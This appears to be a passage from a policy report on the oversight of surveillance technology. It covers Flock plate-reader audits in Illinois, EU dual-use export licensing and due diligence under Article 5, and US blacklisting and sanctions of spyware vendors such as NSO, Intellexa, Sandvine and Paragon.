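In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. Some of the cameras were in Illinois, where a 2023 law forbids sharing number-plate data for investigations of abortion or immigration status. Flock Safety called the press reports false and, citing the sheriff, said the woman's family feared she was hurt and had asked deputies to find her. Records that EFF obtained and published that October contradict much of this account.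 They show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the foetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman.

An audit ordered by the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, found 262 immigration-related searches through the cameras of one Chicago suburb, Mount Prospect, according to Illinois Times. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) reports that the suburb's police chief said he had not known his department had opted into national sharing. Flock then blocked 46 out-of-state agencies from Illinois data, according to Particle.news' *Mount Prospect Police Illegally Shared Plate Reader Data in Texas Abortion Inquiry*. Flock also introduced a filter to reject searches of Illinois cameras if the officer's stated reason included words such as "abortion" or "immigration".

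In August the audit found that US Customs and Border Protection had also been searching Illinois cameras. Flock had given the agency access through a pilot programme that many of its local customers did not know about. According to the Associated Press report reprinted by Capitol Fax (2025), Giannoulias did not say that the searches concerned immigration. Flock's founder, Garrett Langley, paused the federal pilots and admitted that the company had communicated poorly and had not built separate permissions for federal users. Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, told ABC7 Chicago that the episode was a communication error. That description is too mild, because the missing permissions were a fault in the product that no customer could have corrected.

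Flock later began to label federal users and removed them from statewide and national searches, so a local department now has to approve each federal agency individually. This is a stronger control than the word filter because it depends on who is searching, whereas an officer can pass the filter by typing "investigation".

Neither control prevents a local officer from running a search as a favour to immigration agents. The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights described such searches in October 2025. It also found that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had shared data directly with the Border Patrol, and that the Border Patrol had accessed the networks of at least ten more without their explicit permission. Most of this happened before Flock's August changes, so the study is better evidence of the problem than of whether Flock has fixed it. Nobody appears to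 have published a count of forbidden searches before and after the changes. A fall in searches labelled "immigration" could simply mean that officers are avoiding words they now know the system rejects.

### The customers who left

Flock's customers have imposed limits on the company, whereas in the spyware industry that job is supposed to fall to the vendor. The Chicago suburbs of Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts in 2025. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police let theirs expire while they sought stronger protection for the data, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026).

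TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties have dropped Flock since 2021, according to Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance. Of these, 165 left in the first eight months of 2026, including 90 in August. Their reasons included cost, data sharing and misuse by officers. Flock answered that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one that year, but did not disclose the numbers.

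The two claims are difficult to reconcile. Ten new cities for each of the 165 departures would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months, but Flock described itself as serving more than 4,000 communities in August 2025 and more than 5,000 a year later. Flock may count non-renewals more narrowly than Secure Justice does, for instance by leaving out contracts that a city ended early. On either count, Flock is still gaining more customers than it loses.

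Ending a contract can also be slow. Plymouth cancelled its contract after Flock's cameras wrongly flagged a local motoring journalist. In his own account, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, Feder (2026) reports that a month later the company still would not say when it would collect the cameras, and that the police chief had unplugged them. A city that cancels stops the cameras on its own streets from recording its drivers, but cameras in other places will still record them.

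### What the search logs exposed

Flock's logs record who searched, when, and the reason the officer gave. The company keeps them centrally, each department can see searches of its own cameras, and American public records laws often let journalists and campaigners obtain copies. EFF assembled records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that hundreds of these searches, run by more than 50 agencies, were connected with protests.

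The Illinois auditors could start with a forbidden purpose and find searches that no victim had complained about. They could also count them, so the public knows there were at least 262 at Mount Prospect. Nobody has been able to audit spyware this way. When the Italian parliamentary committee searched the Graphite logs for Francesco Cancellato, it had to start with the phone number of a man who already suspected he was a target. NSO counted only allegations.

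Logs can also expose misuse by individual officers. In Kansas, a small-town police chief used Flock 228 times in 2023 to follow his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend, and lost his police licence. But he was able to keep searching for so long because nobody was reading the logs.

The technical difference from spyware is smaller than it appears. The spyware Graphite also keeps a permanent log, but in Italy the intelligence agencies held it themselves. In Illinois, a vendor outside the police held the records, a law named the forbidden purposes, and an official had the authority to audit.

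## Export licences and the exporter's duty to look

The Illinois auditors examined Flock's records after officers had run the forbidden searches. Export licensing involves officials earlier, because a company must get its own government's approval before sending a controlled product abroad. Vendors have often cited that approval as evidence that a sale was proper.

### From application to approval

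In the EU, national authorities decide each case under common rules set out in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. Suppose Alder, the invented spyware vendor, is based in an EU country and wants to sell to an interior ministry outside the EU. It must first check whether its product is on the EU's control list. Systems for delivering and running spyware are listed, so Alder needs a licence however respectable the ministry is.

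Alder's application must give complete information about the end user, the destination and the end use. The authority will normally also want an end-use statement from the buyer. Alder is responsible for the accuracy of what it submits. The ministry is responsible for keeping to its stated purpose, but the authority cannot punish a foreign ministry for failing to do so.

The authority must then weigh sanctions, foreign policy, human rights, the intended use and the risk that the product will end up with someone else. It must also check whether another EU country has refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, the authority must consult it, but can still approve the sale if it explains its decision to the other governments and the Commission. A licence for a single customer normally lasts up to two years, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. Exporting without a licence can lead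 to prosecution.

### The Wassenaar list and the security researchers

Much of the EU's list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member governments agree on what to control but each run their own licensing. Controls on telecoms interception equipment came first, in 2012, after the Libyan government's use of such tools became known, according to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). In December 2013 the Wassenaar governments added controls on systems that search and analyse internet traffic on the scale of a national network, and controls related to "intrusion software", which covertly takes data from a device or changes how it works.

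The governments controlled the products that create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers objected that they rely on the same technology as spyware makers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often has to prove it is real by writing code that exploits it, then explain that code to a manufacturer in another country. Read literally, the new rule could require a licence for that explanation, and users would remain exposed while the researcher waited.

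When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, the security industry protested so strongly that the department withdrew the draft and sought to renegotiate the Wassenaar text. In December 2017 the Wassenaar governments exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. EFF had said years earlier that good rules would be hard to write, and it was right in this case. But the amendment kept the controls on spyware vendors' own products, so the researchers' objection was a reason to narrow the controls rather than to leave spyware uncontrolled.

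Wassenaar's decisions are also not legally binding, and it can add a product to its control list only when all its members agree. In a 2024 white paper, the European Commission proposed putting products on the EU's own list when delays in such groups had left them uncontrolled, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The United States has gone further by imposing its own export controls on advanced AI chips.

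### Israel's licences

Israel is not a member of Wassenaar and licenses spyware under its own 2007 defence export law. A vendor generally needs the defence ministry's permission to market the product to a foreign customer, and again to export it. The same ministry promotes Israeli arms sales, so it may have reasons to approve a sale that are unrelated to the buyer's human rights record.

Israel tightened these rules in late 2021, after the Pegasus revelations and the American blacklisting of NSO. The Israeli press reported in November that the ministry had cut the list of countries approved for cyber exports from 102 to 37, leaving out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. In December the ministry introduced a stricter declaration for government customers, who must promise to use the product only against terrorism and serious crime. The declaration's definitions do not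 treat criticism of the state as terrorism in itself.

The shorter list was probably the more important change, because it does not depend on a customer keeping its word. However, like Paragon's promise to sell only to democracies, it does not stop an approved agency from misusing the product. Israel does not publish its individual licensing decisions, so outsiders cannot check how closely the ministry has kept to the list.

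### What the EU counts as surveillance technology

The EU's 2021 regulation extended its controls to surveillance products that are not on any list. A "cyber-surveillance item" must be "specially designed" to watch people covertly by monitoring, collecting or analysing data from computer or telecoms systems. The Council of the European Union explained in its October 2024 guidelines that covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design, but need not be the only one.

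This definition excludes much of the camera trade. Under the guidelines, cameras that film people in public spaces do not count, because they do not take data from an information system. Three years earlier, the trade publication WorldECR (2021) described official guidance that already excluded most cameras and microphones. Face-recognition software that analyses stored video may count, and so may a complete system that combines cameras with AI. A company that supplied only the cameras for such a system could therefore argue that the rules did not cover its product.

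Phone-extraction tools are a harder case. The Swedish company MSAB, Cellebrite's main European competitor, has exported such tools to India every year since 2023, according to trade data that Human Rights Watch obtained. Sweden's licensing authority pointed out that tools not specially designed for covert surveillance fall outside the definition. That is a fair reading, since a suspect usually knows that the police have taken the phone. But the control list is a separate test, so a tool that gets past a phone's security may be on the list and need a licence, yet not appear in the EU's surveillance statistics because it falls outside the definition.

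### The catch-all clause

Article 5 of the European Union's regulation is the catch-all clause for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that a product is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter is "aware, according to its due diligence findings" that the product is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also pass a stricter law that requires a licence whenever the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

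The authority can act when a product "may be" intended for repression, but the exporter has to report only when it is aware that the product is intended for that use. An exporter that has met the buyer and merely suspects this therefore doesn't have to report it, even though the authority could act on the same suspicion.

The human rights test also does not cover everything a vendor does for a customer. The regulation has separate rules for technical assistance, which includes training and maintenance, and for brokers who arrange sales between two countries outside the EU. Those rules apply to uses connected with weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported arms, but they do not mention repression. Under these rules, a European broker who arranged a sale of Israeli spyware to an African government would not need a licence on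 human rights grounds if the product never entered the EU. The test can still apply to an update sent over the internet, because the regulation treats sending software abroad as an export.

### Whether the exporter has to look

On the narrower of two possible readings of Article 5, an exporter must report what it finds but does not have to search. A company that does no due diligence has no findings, so it never becomes aware of a problem and never has to notify anyone. A competitor that researches its customer may find a problem, have to report it and lose the sale. Human Rights Watch broadly shares this reading and points out that notifying the authority is against the exporter's interest.

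The guidelines, which are not binding, support a stricter reading, though not consistently. The Council of the European Union defined awareness as "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, so a mere possibility is not enough. But it added that an exporter cannot simply be passive and must have taken steps to learn enough to assess the risk. Later in the document, exporters "are required to carry out due diligence" but are only "encouraged" to make the checks it consists of.

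The checks themselves are sensible. The guidelines list "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious, including these:

- The seller advertises the product for covert surveillance.
- Someone has already misused a similar product for repression, or used the product unlawfully against an EU citizen.
- The buyer has obvious ties to a government with a record of repression or serious human rights violations.
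- The buyer belongs to an armed force with such a record.
- The buyer has previously exported surveillance products to countries that used them for repression.

An exporter could check most of these in a few days using public sources. It should also compare the end-use statement with what it knows of the buyer and consider whether the product might be diverted. Blue Coat did not do this when its distributor named an Iraqi ministry.

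Germany's export control office, BAFA, took a firmer line in a leaflet on Article 5 that Human Rights Watch quotes. It warned exporters that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may be "tantamount to awareness" and that doing no due diligence at all is improper, summing this up as "passivity does not protect". This removes much of the advantage of not asking, because a company cannot rely on ignorance it chose.

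BAFA's view is the better one, but its leaflet is only an authority's interpretation of the law, and a court might insist on proof of actual knowledge, especially in a criminal case. BAFA also described the exporter's fault as missing something that anyone in its position would have noticed, which would not cover a hidden plan to spy on journalists, even if a determined investigator could have found it. Member states could settle part of the question by using their power to require a licence on suspicion alone, and the EU could settle it fully by requiring exporters of surveillance technology to investigate and record what they found.

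### What 27 governments disclosed

Spyware and interception systems are on the control list, so the authorities decide whether to license their export even if the exporter has not looked for risks. Human Rights Watch tried to find out how they decide by sending freedom of information requests to licensing authorities in all 27 member states between November 2024 and February 2026, asking for the data they give the Commission for its annual report.

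Seven countries supplied documents: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight authorities, two of them in Belgian regions, replied that they had reported no such exports in five years. The other 12 requests failed, including those to France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters. France did not reply. The Dutch authority refused to release its data, although the responsible ministry had already published a version online. Dutch and Slovenian officials had asked the Commission how to respond, and their refusals copied its suggested wording almost exactly.

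The documents showed that Bulgaria allowed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Security researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and activists. Poland allowed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023, although Rwanda had reportedly used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Researchers could identify the Polish sale only because all the applications Poland received were for one kind of product and it refused none of them.

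The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and that "no such risk was identified". This is more troubling than an admission that nobody had checked. The regulation obliges states to take human rights into account, and refers to the EU's Common Position on arms exports, which requires them to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" of internal repression. Neither rule has much effect if an authority can look at Rwanda and find no risk. Poland may have had reassuring information about the particular buyer, but it did not disclose any.

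A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) described licences that Bulgaria gave Circles, a company affiliated with NSO, between 2018 and 2023. The licences covered exports of tools for locating phones and intercepting calls to 15 destinations, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. Their export codes matched those in documents that the Bulgarian ministry had released. Some of the licences predate the 2021 regulation, so they provide little evidence of whether it works. A licence also does not prove that the company delivered anything. Bulgaria's economy minister said that his ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses". Circles did not reply.

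The study cannot show how common such exports are, because the biggest exporters are missing from it. The European Commission's figures don't show this either. The Commission reports that EU countries received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, including 233 for telecoms interception systems. They granted 293 licences and refused 13, so about 4 percent of decisions were refusals, compared with about 6 percent in 2023. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that controls are lax, since many buyers may be respectable and exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal. Judging the rate would require knowing which products went to which countries.

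### The dispute over the reporting rules

The Commission does not publish that information. Article 26 of the regulation requires its annual report to cover applications for cyber-surveillance items "by item", the countries involved and the decisions taken. But under the Commission's January 2024 reporting guidelines, member states list product types in one spreadsheet and destinations in another, and the Commission publishes the decisions only as a total for the whole EU. A reader can see that someone applied to export to a country, but not what the product was or whether the authority approved the sale. The spreadsheets also give a value in euros for refused sales but not for approved ones, so Human Rights Watch complained that they show what the controls cost European companies but not what those companies earn.

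The Commission replied that few companies exported such products, so more detailed figures might identify them or expose commercial secrets. It added that member states "are solely responsible for licensing decisions".

Human Rights Watch argued that the regulation does not support this degree of secrecy. The Commission's case is somewhat better than that suggests, because the European Union wrote into the preamble that reports should respect commercial confidentiality and avoid helping foreign suppliers undercut a refusal to license an export. But the concern about foreign suppliers applies mainly to refusals. If a European company has already won a licence, a foreign rival gains little from learning about it two years later. The spreadsheets that Human Rights Watch received also contained no company names or technical details. The Commission could at least publish approved exports by product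 and destination, and withhold an entry when publishing it would do demonstrable harm.

The rules may change. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced a general evaluation of the regulation on 25 June 2026. A consultation for specialists closed on 11 September and one for the public on 15 October. The Commission has said that changes may be needed to address new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The evaluation will also cover the competitiveness of European exporters, as the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* explains. The Commission would have to weigh a stricter duty to investigate customers against these aims. Article 26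 of the regulation gives it until 10 September 2028 to report (European Union, 2021).

### Whether a licence moves responsibility to the state

Vendors have a reasonable argument for relying on an export licence. A government is accountable for foreign policy, and its diplomats and intelligence services can learn more about a foreign police force than a vendor's compliance officer can. A vendor that told the licensing authority everything it knew has obeyed the law, so it may seem unfair to blame the vendor later for the state's judgement.

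The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, partly reflects this argument. It will require very large companies to look for and address human rights harm in their operations and supply chains. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive covers the distribution of dual-use products only until the state authorises their export. It does not cover what customers do with the products at any stage.

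In early 2026 the EU amended the directive, limiting it to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and postponing their duties until 2029. Paragon and its American sister company together have far less revenue than that, so even a European vendor several times their size would be exempt.

The argument is weaker elsewhere. It is inconsistent with the UN Guiding Principles, and the California court held NSO liable to WhatsApp even though Israel had approved NSO's sales. The licensing authority also relies heavily on information from the vendor. A vendor that withholds what it knows about a customer, or deliberately avoids finding out, cannot fairly blame the state for an uninformed decision.

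A licence permits the vendor to sell, but does not oblige it to do so, to renew the contract or to keep training a police unit after credible reports of abuse. The authority makes its decision before the customer has used the product, whereas the vendor may be in contact with the customer for years. The regulation lets the authority revoke a licence when circumstances change, but places no general duty on the exporter to report misuse it discovers after delivery. Human Rights Watch has recommended that exporters notify the authorities when they find evidence of possible misuse of listed products, which would make the power to revoke more useful.

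A licence could move responsibility to the state only if some state accepted it. Bulgaria refused to discuss its exports to Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy, and the Commission left the matter to Bulgaria. Human Rights Watch also found that Bulgaria had licensed exports from Circles to NSO and its parent company in Israel. If those companies resold the products, Bulgaria could consider the final customer Israel's concern, while Israel might take the European licence as a sign that someone had already checked. The companies belonged to the same group, so they were better placed than either government to know who the final customer was.

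## Blacklists, sanctions and government purchasing rules

Spyware vendors get export licences from their own governments, and Israel approved NSO's sales to several governments with poor human rights records. In 2021 the United States began to act against foreign spyware vendors without waiting for their governments. It has used a trade blacklist, financial sanctions, visa bans and limits on what its own agencies may buy. Since 2025 it has eased some of these measures.

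### What each measure does to a company

The Commerce Department can put a foreign organisation on the Entity List if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or may do so. It does not need a conviction. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decide together. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), they can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

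A listing restricts what the company can obtain. Anyone who wants to send NSO an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which Commerce refuses by default. The rules also cover American goods that a foreign reseller passes on. But NSO can still sell Pegasus and buy products that fall outside the US rules. Capito, Van Grack and Wren (2021), in *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware*, expected the listing to hurt NSO less than an earlier listing had hurt the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which needed chips made with American technology. They thought NSO might lose some computing services and put off investors, but could probably find other suppliers.

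Treasury sanctions are harsher. They freeze any property the target has in the United States or in American hands, and generally forbid Americans to deal with the target at all. They also apply to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people or companies, as the law firm Willkie (2024) explained when Treasury sanctioned people linked to Intellexa.

Visa bans apply to individuals. An executive who cannot enter the United States will find it harder to meet American investors or officials, but the company can keep operating without that person.

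The fourth measure affects demand. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or "significant risks of improper use by a foreign government", as quoted by Access Now. A vendor whose foreign customers behave well can still sell to American agencies, so the order offers a reward as well as a penalty.

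Paragon seems to have wanted that reward. *Paragon Solutions Spyware* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a press report that the company asked for a list of allied countries where the United States would not object to it selling Graphite. People familiar with the matter suggested that the list had 35 countries, most of them in the EU. This is good evidence that a large potential buyer can influence whom a vendor supplies. It also means Paragon was relying partly on American foreign policy to choose its customers.

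### NSO's five years on the list

Commerce listed NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware vendor, in November 2021. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) that both had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Sources apparently close to NSO have since called the decision "entirely political" and complained that Biden's officials never explained it. Commerce did give its reasons, but it referred only to "investigative information" and did not publish the evidence, so NSO could fairly complain that it had little to rebut.

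NSO has spent heavily on getting off the list. *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports at least $7.6 million in American lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, and at least $190,000 more in 2025. The company tried and failed to get a meeting with Biden's national security adviser and to have the listing raised when Biden met Israel's prime minister in July 2022. In May 2025, under President Trump, National Security Council officials turned its lobbyists away, saying the company had not been open about why it wanted to meet.

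In autumn 2025 NSO announced that American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds had acquired it. In November it named David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Friedman promised to use his ties to the administration to rebuild NSO's American business and recruit police agencies as customers. NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, stepped down in early 2026.

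American ownership might help NSO even if it stays on the list. Panagiotopoulos pointed out that the Entity List applies only to foreign companies, so a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant. NSO would probably escape only some of the restrictions if it kept developing its software in Israel, because the listed Israeli company would still need licences for American technology.

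It is unclear how far the purchase has gone. In May 2026, an NPR article published by Michigan Public, *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, reported that NSO was still on the list and that its ownership was uncertain. Summer Lee, a Democratic member of Congress, asked Commerce that month for a briefing on the purchase. By early December, nobody had reported that either NSO or Candiru had come off the list.

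### Intellexa and the three people Treasury removed

The US Commerce Department added Intellexa to its Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned two people and five companies in the group, accusing them of developing, running and distributing spyware used to target Americans, including officials and journalists (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium*, 2024). These were the first US sanctions over the alleged misuse of spyware, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025).

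The sanctions did not stop Intellexa's sales. In September 2024, officials said the company had continued to sell spyware since March, and Treasury sanctioned five more people and another company (CyberScoop, *Treasury hits Predator spyware makers with more sanctions*). Shortly before, researchers had found signs of likely new customers in countries including Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Madagascar. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reports that use of Predator appeared to slow in 2025 but continued in Iraq and probably Pakistan. The researchers who found this warned that Intellexa might simply have become better at hiding its servers.

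On 30 December 2025 Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of these people. According to CyberScoop's summary of the original accusations, Merom Harpaz managed one of Intellexa's companies, Andrea Gambazzi effectively owned two others, and Sara Hamou arranged offshore companies. Treasury's notice gave no reason. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the department later told Reuters the three had asked it to reconsider and had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa.

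There is a good argument for lifting sanctions on people who have really left the company, since they have less reason to leave if sanctions never end. But Treasury did not publish the evidence of separation that the three had shown it, and Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said the public deserved to know. Less than two months later, a Greek court convicted one of the three over Predator. The verdict makes the lack of published evidence harder to defend, although it concerned past conduct and so does not prove that Treasury was wrong about the separation.

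### New companies and the affiliates rule

*Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) described Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. This structure makes it difficult to blacklist, because when a listing names some of the companies, the business can move to the others or to a new one.

Suppose Commerce lists Alder, the invented spyware vendor, and Alder sets up a subsidiary called Birch. Under the rules in force in December 2026, Alder's listing does not automatically cover Birch. A supplier can sell Birch American servers without the special licence, as long as the servers are not destined for Alder. Commerce can add Birch by name, but only after finding out about it, and by then Alder may have set up a third company.

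In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap by extending listings to companies at least half owned by listed companies. In November it suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

Even if it were in force, the affiliates rule would miss some new companies. If Alder's founder owned Birch personally, Alder's listing would not cover Birch, but Treasury sanctions on the founder would cover it if the founder owned at least half. This is one practical reason the December 2025 removals matter. The companies Treasury named remain under sanctions, but a new company belonging to Gambazzi would no longer be frozen automatically because of him. A founder could avoid both rules by holding 49 percent of a new company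 while unsanctioned friends held the rest.

Diplomacy also affects who goes on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the responsible committee had approved listing the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Whether a vendor is listed may therefore depend on its home country's influence as well as its own conduct.

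### What Sandvine promised

Sandvine, then based in Canada, made network equipment that internet providers use to classify traffic and that governments can use to block websites. The US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in February 2024 because customers had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship, and to target activists, including by helping to deliver spyware. The company was "in a state of crisis" after the listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024).

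In September 2024 Sandvine, since renamed AppLogic Networks, published a plan for reform that is still on its website. The company admitted that governments had misused its products and that its response to past reports had been insufficient. It had tried legal and technical remedies and concluded that they "are not enough". It now believed the most reliable way to prevent misuse was to leave countries that lacked a firm commitment to internet freedom and the rule of law. It planned to leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as non-democratic, and others where it thought the threat to digital rights was too high.

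NSO's policy is to attach conditions to risky sales. Sandvine had decided, under severe pressure, that it could not control such customers.

The Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the list in October 2024. The table compares the company's promises with what it and its critics had reported by February 2026.

| Promise | Deadline | Reported position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave 24 more countries, after 32 already left | 31 March 2025 for Egyptian government customers, 31 December 2025 for the rest | Company says the exit from "over 20" non-democracies was complete on 31 December 2025 |
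| Give 1 percent of profits to groups that protect internet freedom and repair digital abuses | From 2025 | Company still looking for a recipient |
| Replace the owners, board, chief executive and name | Name in 2025 | Done |
| Consult rights groups and people affected | None | Company is an observer at the Global Network Initiative, a human rights forum, but cancelled a meeting with Egyptian groups |
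| Have an ethics committee review business decisions, and watch for misuse in the remaining countries | None | Company reports a new due diligence policy and a public helpline |
| Appoint a human rights adviser who reports to the board | None | Company reports a new governance framework without mentioning the adviser |

The promise to leave is the most important one, and outsiders cannot yet confirm that the company kept it. In February 2026 Access Now, the Committee to Protect Journalists and nine other organisations asked the company for documents proving its exit from Egypt and a report on any equipment still there. In their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), they put the number of websites blocked in Egypt at 630 or more. They also complained that the company had cancelled the meeting with Egyptian groups at the last minute, citing staff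 safety.

The continued blocking does not show that the company broke its promise. The letter's main example, the news site Zawia3, was blocked in February 2025, before the first Egyptian deadline. Egypt may also have bought equipment from another vendor. But old Sandvine devices could still be blocking sites, just as Cellebrite's tool kept working in Russia after Cellebrite left.

It is also unclear who now answers for the promises. AppLogic Networks calls itself a new entity, distinct from Sandvine, and says it helped "Sandvine Corporation" complete the withdrawal. The rights groups treat the two as the same company. If AppLogic disowned the old equipment, people harmed by it could have a claim only against a company that has given up its business.

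The Commerce Department may have removed Sandvine too early. The company still had to leave 24 countries, and its last deadline for doing so was more than a year away. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), officials promised to monitor its progress, and Christopher Le Mon of the State Department said the case showed that "these tools work". Access Now's *Proceed with caution* agreed that targeted sanctions had influenced the company but warned against removing companies prematurely. The government needed to show other vendors that reform would be rewarded, but it could have done so in stages, for example by first granting licences for democratic markets and removing the company only after an independent reviewer had checked its withdrawals.

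Leaving a country may also do little for the people who live there. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that in 2023 the Pakistani authorities replaced a monitoring system that used Sandvine equipment with a more advanced one from China's Geedge Networks. The new system also relied on products from an American and a French company. The switch came before the US listing, so the listing did not cause it, but it shows that a government can find another supplier quickly.

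### Paragon's contract with US immigration enforcement

The executive order on spyware had its first public test in 2024, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. A week after the press reported the deal in October, the government paused the work to check whether the contract complied with the order. The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners then bought Paragon for $500 million, rising to $900 million if the company met its targets, according to Calcalist's *Spyware startup Paragon acquired for up to $900M by investment firm AE*.

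In August 2025, after the Graphite attacks on Italian activists and journalists had become public, the Trump administration lifted the stop-work order. Access Now pointed out that reviving the contract did not prove that anyone had finished the review. The Italian case was the kind of foreign misuse that the executive order tells agencies to consider, and the public still does not know how ICE assessed it.

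ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026. On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware by the agency's investigators. He said it would help them deal with terrorist organisations that use encrypted messaging, and that ICE complied with the executive order. He did not name the product.

Access Now reads this disclosure as confirmation that ICE used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases. NPR was more cautious, which seems justified because the disclosure confirms that ICE uses spyware but not which vendor supplied it. The Department of Homeland Security told NPR that it had not "entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc.", which does not rule out a contract with Paragon's sister company REDLattice or with a third party that bundles several products. NPR found no contract between ICE and REDLattice in public records.

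The order is still in force, and Panagiotopoulos cites reports that the White House does not plan to rescind it. But a purchasing rule loses much of its influence over vendors if they cannot see that misuse by a foreign customer costs them American sales. In 2025, Paragon lost two Italian customers and regained an American one.

REDLattice also plans to go public around the end of 2026 by merging with Bold Eagle Acquisition Corp., a shell company already listed on Nasdaq. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that public filings would make the business more transparent and that shareholders could put pressure on it by voting or selling their shares. She added that for policymakers trying to limit the spread of spyware, "this isn't a good sign". The filings should show revenue and legal risks, but probably not which governments are customers.

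Campaigners have started to lobby the investors behind Paragon. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) reports that Access Now wrote to four pension funds on 28 September 2026 about their investments in AE Industrial. These funds might care more about their reputation than a specialist defence investor would, but they invest in Paragon only indirectly and may have no say over its customers.

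### The Pall Mall Process

American measures have little effect on a vendor that needs neither American technology nor American customers. France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to develop shared rules for a wider group of governments. It covers spyware and other commercial hacking services, and its participants accept that governments can have legitimate uses for them against crime and terrorism. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states, based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

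Governments both regulate spyware vendors and buy from them. If they bought only from vendors that met a common standard, other vendors would lose a large part of their market. The code does not oblige them to do this, and some of the governments most likely to misuse spyware have no reason to join.

The next step is to work out what the standard should require of companies, and NSO has advertised its response to the consultation. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called this "process abuse" and urged the organisers to disqualify the company, according to The Record. A French official, speaking anonymously, said French judges were still investigating Pegasus and called the facts "extremely serious".

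Others in the process want vendors with bad records to take part, in the hope of reforming them. So far the most active vendors have not been the ones whose products caused the worst abuses, and rules written with only the better companies might lead the rest to operate even more secretly. Both sides could get much of what they want if the organisers separated consultation from approval. NSO can provide useful information about how the trade works without being allowed to advertise its participation. The organisers could publish every submission with a statement that it implies no endorsement, and require proof of reform before a vendor helps draft the standard.

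### Have the measures deterred anyone?

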